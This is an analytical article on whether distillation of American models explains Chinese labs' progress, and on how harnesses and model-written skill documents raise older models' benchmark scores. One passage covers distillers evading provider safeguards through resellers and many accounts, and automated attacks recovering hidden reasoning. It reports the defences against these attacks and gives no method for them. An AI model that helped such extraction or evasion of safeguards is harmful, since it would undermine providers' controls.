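Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, IBTimes UK reports. China's commerce ministry said on 27 July that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, that Chinese companies had long invested in basic research, and that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). The Chinese regulators who met American officials in Chengdu the same month were less combative, defending distillation as a standard technique but saying they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

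A US official familiar with those talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The history of the gap fits the official's view poorly. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index puts the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024" and place most of the ones they describe in 2025 and 2026. Distillation may still have contributed, since earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have grown further in 2025 without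 the later ones. SCSP says that benchmark data cannot separate gains due to Chinese engineering from those due to distillation.

### How much data the campaigns yielded

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, tried to judge the campaigns by their size. In Interconnects, he assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies his assumption to each company separately.

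| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

Lambert considers the amounts for MiniMax and Moonshot large enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next large model. He may have slightly underestimated the effect, because the top of DeepSeek's token range is close to the 4 billion that Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones, which adds little to a model's reasoning.

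Even for MiniMax, Lambert doubts that the data was crucial, since a teacher model's outputs can make a student model worse and working out how to use them is itself a research problem. He also sees API access as a substitute for chips, because a laboratory that can't buy enough of them to generate training data can pay to generate it with someone else's model.

### If reinforcement learning does most of the work

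The main argument against the accusers is that distillation supplies only part of a model's abilities. Lambert sees it as a start that reinforcement learning must build on, and the model has to generate its own attempts for that stage. As laboratories put more into reinforcement learning, the teacher's share of the final performance shrinks. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, goes further, calling the teacher's data a cheap way to start and saying that cutting Chinese laboratories off from it would not severely hamper them. His main evidence is R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

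However, fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can add little to a model's final score and still save a lot of computation during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on groups of 16 attempts, and a model learns nothing from a group with no successes. If a model solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of its groups will contain a success. If fine-tuning first raises its success rate to one in 20, 56% of them will, so at the start it learns from about 35 times as many groups. The advantage shrinks as the model without fine-tuning improves, and both may end up at a similar level. Reinforcement learning would then account for most of the final score.

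Millidge replies that laboratories rarely get stuck at this point. If they do, they can sample many attempts, fine-tune the model on the best ones and repeat, though this takes extra compute. He thinks the harder problems are building a wide variety of training tasks and checking the results reliably, which a laboratory has to solve for itself.

But Anthropic also accuses distillers of using Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek of having it grade answers against a list of criteria. If this happened on a large scale, American models contributed to the stage of training that is supposed to be independent of them. Lambert thinks the scale was small, since the numbers for DeepSeek were tiny and a model like Fable 5 would be too expensive to use as a grader. But he also says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning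 set today, and a stronger model can write them.

R1-Zero is also better evidence that a model can learn to reason without a teacher than that it can do so as quickly as with one. Millidge concedes that the method was less efficient and its results "slightly wonky". DeepSeek demonstrated it mainly on problems whose answers a program can check quickly. The abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude involve long sequences of actions, so each attempt takes more computation and success is rarer at first. The experiment is also hard to repeat cleanly now, because reasoning traces are all over the internet. Microsoft says that one of its recent models learned to reason from scratch, but Millidge doubts that the company removed all such traces from the training data.

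OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) stresses the value of a model's exact reasoning traces to anyone training a rival. OpenAI had trained two copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the copy with the exact traces usually did better. After further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning, that copy did better only when the students could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other copy did better. Asianet Newsable describes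 the same result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted at higher budgets.

That is roughly what we would expect if Lambert's account is right, since reinforcement learning removed much of the difference between the two copies. But both copies learned from the same teacher, so the experiment only tests how much hiding the reasoning helps. Measuring what distillation contributed would require a third copy trained without a teacher.

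Millidge also argues that human experts could replace the teacher model. American laboratories pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for solutions written by specialists, and he sees no reason why Chinese laboratories could not do the same with Chinese specialists. He thinks they distil because it is vastly cheaper. He seems right that the alternative is possible, but it would cost much more and take time to organise, so switching to it would still cause a delay. unwire.hk quotes an X user who says that many Chinese mathematics PhDs sell their work to American data companies because these pay more. This is only one post, but it suggests that China has the experts and that its laboratories have so far chosen not to outbid the Americans.

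### Epoch AI's estimate of the savings

In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate the benefit of distillation by comparing it with the shortage of compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation could let a follower approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

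A factor of three to five would narrow a tenfold compute gap to two to three times. Each doubling of compute tends to bring a similar improvement, so it makes sense to measure the gap in doublings. By that measure, a factor of three covers about half of the gap and a factor of five about 70%. If Epoch AI's guess is right, distillation accounts for a substantial part of the catching up, but other causes still account for a good deal of it.

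Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this guess is thin. Its first example is the set of Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. On GPQA, they matched models with several times more pretraining compute, and on MATH they matched models with at least a hundred times more. Such a large difference between benchmarks is suspicious. The comparison also counts everything the models gained by learning to reason at length as a benefit of distillation, though reinforcement learning without a teacher could have produced some of those gains.

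The second example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. The compute needed for pretraining is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so at equal size six times fewer tokens means about six times less compute. But distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3's developers built it, and Epoch AI therefore treats the figure as an upper limit.

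Epoch AI's third example is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This test is easy on the smaller model, because many everyday questions don't need the stronger one. OpenAI also has fuller access to its own models than an outside laboratory distilling from them would.

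These savings are also on a training run, whereas the tenfold gap is in total spending. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. Suppose a laboratory puts 30% of its compute into final runs, and distillation makes those five times as productive. Its whole budget then achieves as much as one 2.2 times as large ($0.7 + 0.3 \times 5$). Distillation may also save some experiments, which would raise the figure. These figures are for what a laboratory could save, and Epoch AI's examples can't show how much any Chinese laboratory actually saved.

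### Copying the method without the outputs

Rivals can also catch up by replicating the leader's methods, which doesn't require a teacher model. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and they reconstruct methods from whatever the leader publishes. Even the news that something is possible helps, as it did after o1-preview. Epoch AI's best example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Outsiders could not run AlphaFold 2 during those months, so they had almost nothing to distil.

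Epoch AI's other example is the group of laboratories that released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. But anyone with access to o1 could collect its answers throughout, as the Shanghai team did, so this example doesn't separate replication from distillation the way the AlphaFold 2 example does.

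Epoch AI doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a team that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. The richer laboratories can also learn from DeepSeek by reading its papers and hiring its researchers. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

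Chinese ingenuity and honest replication don't necessarily account for all the catching up that distillation fails to explain. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, names industrial espionage as another route for China to catch up, along with efforts to close the computing gap by smuggling chips, using foreign hardware remotely and producing chips at home.

### What happens when access tightens

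The best evidence would come from cutting some laboratories off from the models they distill and watching what happens to their own models. American companies began doing something like this in autumn 2026. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers harvest from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is an equivalent reduction.

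Distillers typically hide their identity by reaching Claude through resellers, and they spread their requests over many accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic's new defences limit how reasoning data can move between accounts, use a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and impose bans and usage caps on persistent offenders. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue. OpenAI followed in November with stronger safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request 0.2% of the time on the new model, compared with 54% on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards.

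Anthropic's figure counts only the distillation it can recognise, so a campaign that got better at hiding would look like a reduction in distillation. But distillation does seem to have become harder for Chinese developers. unwire.hk reports a researcher's estimate that getting usable data may now take ten attempts instead of one. Employees of Chinese AI companies say that extracting the full reasoning of the best American models is becoming almost impossible, according to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a South Korean report based on interviews by The Information.

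These defences create a natural experiment because the American companies decided when to tighten access, and their timing had nothing to do with how good the Chinese laboratories' own research was. If distillation is the core of the Chinese laboratories' strategy, their later open-weight models should fall further behind, especially in the skills that distillers sought from Claude. If Millidge is right, the laboratories should be delayed only briefly, if at all, as they spend more on experts and computation instead.

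The experiment does not fully cut off distillation. A 90% cut to the 150 to 400 billion tokens Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax would leave 15 to 40 billion, as much as the whole Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. Even a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. Distillers can also switch to another teacher model. DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. IBTimes UK identifies the models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, but cautions that no public technical evidence supports the claim. If the claim is true, neither model shows what happens without an American teacher. Distillers can also use strong open-weight models as teachers, which API defences do not affect.

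American chip policy changed at almost the same time. From 19 November, US rules required foreign data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced Nvidia computing power to Chinese companies, though existing providers had 90 days' grace. SBS reports that Moonshot had already withdrawn from a $150 million deal for such chips in Indonesia. A Chinese slowdown in 2027 could result from either change.

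Early scores give only limited evidence of how defences against distillation affect the gap between American and Chinese models. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models, and the American models had improved. More importantly, developers use data from a teacher model early in further training, so models released that autumn may still have benefited from data collected before the defences were in place.

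The closest thing to a measurement is an estimate from inside DeepSeek, which The Information reported from one anonymous source. By that estimate, a complete block on distilling American models could widen the gap with the best of them, now three to six months, to nine months. Distillation would then be worth three to six months. Losing that much time would matter a great deal to a company selling a model, but it would be far from enough to stop Chinese progress. The estimate is still a guess, though the people who made it know their own training data better than outsiders do.

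Comparing scores on individual skills could separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of losing access to Claude's outputs better than comparing overall scores. A chip shortage should slow progress in mathematics and coding alike. Losing Claude's outputs as training data should slow coding and tool use more than mathematics, because many other models can already supply training data for mathematics. This comparison will have to wait for models whose developers collected their training data after November 2026.

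## How much can an older model improve without retraining?

Unlike distillation, a better harness can raise a model's score without changing its weights. In published tests, switching harnesses has changed a model's score by as little as about one percentage point and as much as about 80. The largest gains come from replacing a harness that limited the model's performance, so they are a poor guide to how much a model already in a good harness could gain.

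### What the parts of a harness do

A harness gives a model tools by acting on the text the model writes. It runs code, searches the web or opens a file, and adds the result to what the model reads next. A model that often gets long multiplications wrong can then write one line of Python and read the answer.

The harness also manages the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. On a long task, the harness has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested the effect of dropping it. In each episode, gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, saw a fact early on and later had to pick it from ten options. With the full history, the model was right in all 200 episodes. After the harness had dropped the fact, the model was right in only 15, about what guessing would give. When it could look the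 fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. Dropping old text therefore does the most damage when a task depends on something the model saw only once or worked out for itself.

A model's notes can serve as its memory. In the same experiment, the model's score rose from 7.5% to 28.5% when an added sentence invited it to repeat any information to carry forward. The notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of episodes, but the model answered correctly in all of those. A harness can also load written procedures for a type of task, including ones that a stronger model wrote.

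Retries help only if the harness can recognise a right answer. If a model solves a task one time in five, it will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time, but if the harness submits one of the five at random, the success rate is still 20%. If the harness instead submits the first answer that passes a check, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the success rate rises to 46%. A perfect check would raise it to 67%.

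Checks also keep a model from stopping too early. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), AI agents build harnesses, and other models then work in them. In a harness built by Claude Opus 5.5, the working model ran the existing tests before finishing a programming task. In the standard Claude Code harness, the same model declared the task complete and failed the hidden test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Because a percentage point means different things on different benchmarks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement. To calculate it, they take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score with and without the new technique. They then estimate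 the compute $C'$ that would be needed to reach the higher score without the technique:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations scores 40%, and a new harness raises its score to 50%. If a model of the same family would need $5 \times 10^{24}$ training operations to score 50% in the old harness, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5.

Most of Davidson and colleagues' estimates are lower bounds drawn from published scores, because they ran no experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so on those benchmarks the tools improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

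Most of the techniques they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. But many of them, including Toolformer, involve fine-tuning, which is cheap but still changes the weights. Three that leave the weights alone are:

| Technique | CEG | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a few worked examples to the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 times higher |
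| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent harness | over 10 on HumanEval (short programming problems) | about 80 times higher |

An older model that is cheap to run can lose its price advantage when it is improved without retraining. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator helps mainly with arithmetic, whereas extra training compute tends to help across many subjects. The figures date from 2023, and models such as R1 now reason step by step without being asked, so telling them to do so would probably add little.

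A new model can usually use the same technique that improves an old one, so even a large compute-equivalent gain (CEG) doesn't mean the old model catches up. A technique with a CEG of 10 would bring an old model level with one trained on ten times the compute only if the newer model didn't use it.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Agent harnesses have become much more elaborate since 2023. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied more recent ones using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on eight benchmarks, in areas such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most benchmarks have results from one general-purpose harness and one designed for that benchmark.

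Most of the specialised harnesses raised accuracy, though some needed many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, switching harnesses gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of progress in algorithms, because they estimate that such progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year.

They also asked whether harnesses or models explain more of the variation in scores. A regression on the benchmark and the cost of the run explained about 52% of it. Adding the harness then improved the fit more than adding the model did.

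The regression doesn't show that choosing a good harness matters more than choosing a good model, because it holds cost fixed. Better models often cost more to run, so holding cost fixed removes part of their advantage. The result also depends on which models and harnesses are in the data. All 18 models were frontier models from various dates, and adding much weaker ones would raise the share that models explain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their gains are relative to one general-purpose harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Most of the specialised harnesses appear on a single benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a harness's effect from the benchmark's, and some may be overfitted to it. The data also don't follow harnesses over time, so they don't show how much a typical old model has gained as harnesses improved.

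Evidence is mixed on whether a new harness changes how models rank. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58% chance that two models would keep their order when both switched harness, compared with 50% by chance. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, models mostly kept their order. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 harnesses and over 70 model configurations that found the rank order stable even though scores were hard to predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes only about 1% of the variance in scores to particular pairings of model and harness. These results are compatible if most harnesses shift all models' scores by similar amounts, since small differences in those shifts can still swap two models whose scores are close.

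### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple computer games that come without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran the same model in two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

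The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and the same for every company's models. It sends back the visible record of earlier turns, including any notes the model chose to write, and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

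| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day. The higher-scoring run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The gap suggests how much a harness can lower a model's score, though Astra was brand new, so it doesn't show an older model improving. The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so the harness effect varies even for one model on one benchmark. Because scores in the Provider Adapter are so close to 100%, the true difference may also be larger than the test can measure.

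Lencevicius tried to find out which component matters most, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The gap between the two harnesses was 63 points. With the Standard harness's invitation to take notes kept in place, summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap without preserving any hidden reasoning. Without the invitation, summarising closed only 43%, and preserving the reasoning closed the rest. So notes and preserved reasoning may partly substitute for each other. Each result rests on a single run per game, and Astra may differ. But Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning turned off also suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation.

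ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It considers the Standard harness fairer for comparing models from different companies, and thinks a future AI with human-level generality should need nothing more. But the other score is more useful to customers who want to know what Astra can do in practice, because OpenAI sells the features that produced it.

### Older models in newer harnesses

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a retest of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and summaries. It also wrote only a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the explanation fits Lencevicius's independent experiments.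 According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, though a perfect score also requires few actions.

Older models have a longer record on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on the public leaderboard with nine different harnesses and scored between 33.6% and 63.4%. One harness, epam-ai-run, appeared with it on three dates, scoring 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8%. Some of that 23-point gain may come from new weights rather than a better harness, because Anthropic released two sets of weights under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the leaderboard's labels often leave out the version. The range across the nine harnesses compares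 the best with the worst, so it exaggerates the gain from a typical switch.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, avoided the labelling problem by running the models themselves. Their benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks that each require an agent to reproduce a published paper's result using the paper's code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in a harness called CORE-Agent, but 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The older GPT-5 solved 84.6% in Codex CLI, 33 points more than GPT-5.4 solved in CORE-Agent.

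Differences in the agents' approaches, recorded in the logs, help explain this. Across all the models, agents that repaired the paper's original code succeeded 95% of the time, while agents that gave up on it and wrote their own succeeded 68% of the time. Agents running in Codex CLI repaired the original code far more often. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often tried to read the answer off an image of a chart, which worked only about half the time when it was a last resort.

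A harness built for one field can also beat a good general one. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests how well agents analyse data on where genes are active in tissue. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, the field-specific harness.

Some systems go further and combine several models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one for a benchmark of visual puzzles. The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle: 21 by GPT-5.2, seven by Gemini 3 and one by Claude Opus 4.5. The models get the puzzle as text in some attempts and as an image in others, and in some they write a program to solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and vote on which two answers to submit.

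This system scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting for $1.90 per puzzle, and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6% for $2.40. The system therefore gained 20 points over its main component for about 20 times the cost, although failed API calls inflated the bill. Using judges to choose between answers helped, getting seven more answers right on the public puzzles than a majority vote would have. The component models were all recent when Land built the system, and single models released soon afterwards narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Land expects this to continue. Elaborate harnesses can therefore achieve, earlier and at a higher cost, what the next model will do alone.

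When both harnesses are already good, switching may achieve very little. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran two models on the same 80 private programming tasks, first in their developers' own harnesses and then in a neutral one, deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate went from 48.8% to 50.0%, and GPT-5.5's from 55.6% to 54.4%. With so few tasks, a real difference of several points could easily have gone undetected, but a gap like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would have been obvious. This result is the best reason to think that most of the very large gains come from fixing a serious handicap, such as lost memory, and that an old model can get them only once.

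### Why a newer harness can fail an older model

Developers write harnesses for the models they have, so a harness may rely on abilities that older models lack. For example, some harnesses let the model decide what to write down. Astra kept compact notes on rules, coordinates and plans, which helped it do well in ARC-AGI-3. But gpt-6-luna usually left out the one fact it would need later, so letting it take notes helped much less than giving it a full history.

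Long tasks require a model to be highly reliable at each step. Suppose a harness lets a model work through 50 steps on its own, and any mistake ruins the result. A model that gets 99% of steps right will succeed 61% of the time, compared with 8% for a model that gets 95% right. The less reliable model might work better in an old harness that has a person check the work every few steps.

Other requirements must be met for a technique to work at all. The judges in Land's system read between 30,000 and 80,000 tokens at once, so the standard version of GPT-4, which launched with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, could not have served as one. A harness that preserves hidden reasoning can't improve a model this way if the model doesn't produce any. Davidson and colleagues also note that many techniques work only once a model is large enough.

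A harness can also suit one model's habits and not another's, even if both models are strong. Nadgir and colleagues' results on CORE-Bench include a striking case:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

CORE-Agent was by far the worst harness for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. The reasoning settings differed between some of these runs, and each task is worth 2.6 points, so small differences mean little. But neither factor can explain a 44-point gap between two harnesses for GPT-5.4.

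*Singularity-Bench* found that the better of two harnesses depended on the model using it. With the Chinese model GLM 5.3, a harness built by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435 and one built by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.094. With MiniMax M3, Sol's harness scored 0.072 and DeepSeek's scored 0.366. Sol's harness doesn't let a model finish while programs are still running, or if it has changed files without running any check. These rules could help a model that knows how to satisfy them but keep other models from finishing. The comparison used only five tasks, though, and a bug in DeepSeek's harness spoiled two of the runs with GLM 5.3.

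Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this problem will grow. A company that owns both a model and a harness can train the model inside the harness and adjust each to the other. Older models and other companies' models would then gain less from that harness. They found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, as they would expect if joint training helped, but they say they can't tell from their data whether it was the reason. Arjmandi's results give this explanation little support, since neither developer's harness had a clear advantage on average.

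### Four reasons an old model's score can change

A model's published score can rise after its release for several reasons, but only a better harness makes the original model more useful.

An older model's score may have risen because the test changed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR introduced a new task suite in January 2026, the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, an 11% increase for the same model. Correcting errors in a test can also raise or lower scores. Before releasing CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors such as wrong reference answers, and 20 in which an agent could reach the answer by a shortcut. Fixing a wrong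 reference answer tends to raise the score of a model that solves the task correctly, while closing a shortcut tends to lower the score of any model that used it.

An older model's score can change without anyone running the model again, because the statistical fit behind the score can change. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to a model's successes and failures crosses 50%, so a different way of fitting the curve gives a different horizon. Epoch AI estimates all the scores in its Capabilities Index together, so new results for one model can slightly shift another's score.

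Finally, a model's name may now refer to different weights. OpenAI has updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without renaming it, although it normally keeps the weights of a model in its API fixed. The name Claude 3.5 Sonnet also covers two versions with different weights.

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the exact version of the model and the test, and the result of each task. If the task results are identical and only the headline number has changed, the fit caused the change. If the task results differ, rerunning the same weights on the same tasks in both harnesses shows whether the harness caused the difference. Each run needs several repeats because small samples can mislead. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one harness setting changed GPT-4o's score on a simulated customer service test by 27 points, but that was a difference of four tasks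 out of 15.

### Why launch-day scores can overstate the gap

When a company launches a model, it usually tests it in an up-to-date harness and compares the result with scores that older models got months earlier. Suppose an old model came out in January and a new one in October, and somebody tests both in both harnesses. These numbers are invented:

| | January harness | October harness |
|---|---|---|
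| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 60% | 70% |

The launch announcement reports a 30-point gap between the models, 70% against 40%. The gap is 20 points if both models use the January harness, and 15 if both use the October one, so between a third and a half of the reported gap comes from the harness. A company that kept the old model and updated its harness would gain 15 of the 30 points.

The size of the correction depends on how well the old model performs with the new harness. If it reached only 42% with that harness, the launch-day gap would be nearly accurate. The new model's score may also rise later, as developers learn to build harnesses around it. So no standard correction works for launch-day scores, and evaluators have to retest the old model.

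TNW admits that when Astra came out, it and much of the press similarly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With both in the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points. OpenAI's own test suggests that giving Sol a better harness too would not have closed the gap. With preserved reasoning and summaries, Sol still scored only 38.3%. That score was on the public games, where Sol had also done better than on the non-public games in the official harness.

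## Can a stronger model write instructions that make a weaker one better?

People write most harnesses, but a model can write parts of one too. If a strong model could put what it does well into a skill document, a procedure that another model reads while it works, a company could pass some of that ability to a cheaper model without retraining it. In several 2026 experiments that tried this, the cheaper model usually improved, sometimes enormously, but much of the gain often came from practice on graded tasks rather than from the strong model.

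### How a model writes a skill document

The usual method is a loop that requires a set of tasks a program can score. A working model, which will eventually do the job, attempts a batch of these tasks. An author model reads the record of those attempts, including the tool calls, error messages and scores, and writes or edits a document. The working model then tries again with the new version, its weights unchanged. The same loop can edit a prompt, a memory file or a tool.

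*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) sets strict limits on each round of edits to the instructions. The working model attempts 40 tasks, and the author model reviews the successes and failures in groups of eight, so that recurring mistakes stand out more than one-off ones. The author model may make at most four edits. The new version is kept only if it scores higher on a separate set of tasks, and few versions do. With GPT-5.5 as both author and working model, the final documents contained one to four rounds of accepted edits and were at most 1,995 tokens long. Producing each document took between 21 million and 214 million tokens, but the developer has to do this only once.

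Without such limits, a later edit can undo an earlier one. In an example from *SKILLADAM* (2026), one edit instructs a travel-planning agent to choose the cheapest trip, a later edit instructs it to add more attractions, and the trips then go over budget. The paper's method has the author model keep a list of known problems and attempted fixes, and allows only small edits after a change that helped some tasks and hurt others.

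### GPT-4o's functions in a 9B model

An author model can also write code, which leaves the working model less to do. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), Guo, Qi and colleagues tried this with ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a model types commands to find and move objects. They collected GPT-4o's successful runs from 200 training tasks, and GPT-4o then turned the recurring patterns into five Python functions. A typical pattern is to search for an object by going to each likely place in turn, opening it if it opens, and stopping when the object turns up.

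They gave the same functions to other models and tested those models on 134 new tasks. They repeated this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, where GPT-4o's library had 20 functions.

| Model | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, alone | WebArena, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
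| GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

Guo and colleagues report gains relative to each model's starting score. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on ALFWorld is 80.8% by this measure, or 44 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B's gain on WebArena looks largest, at 85.3%, but is only 8.6 points.

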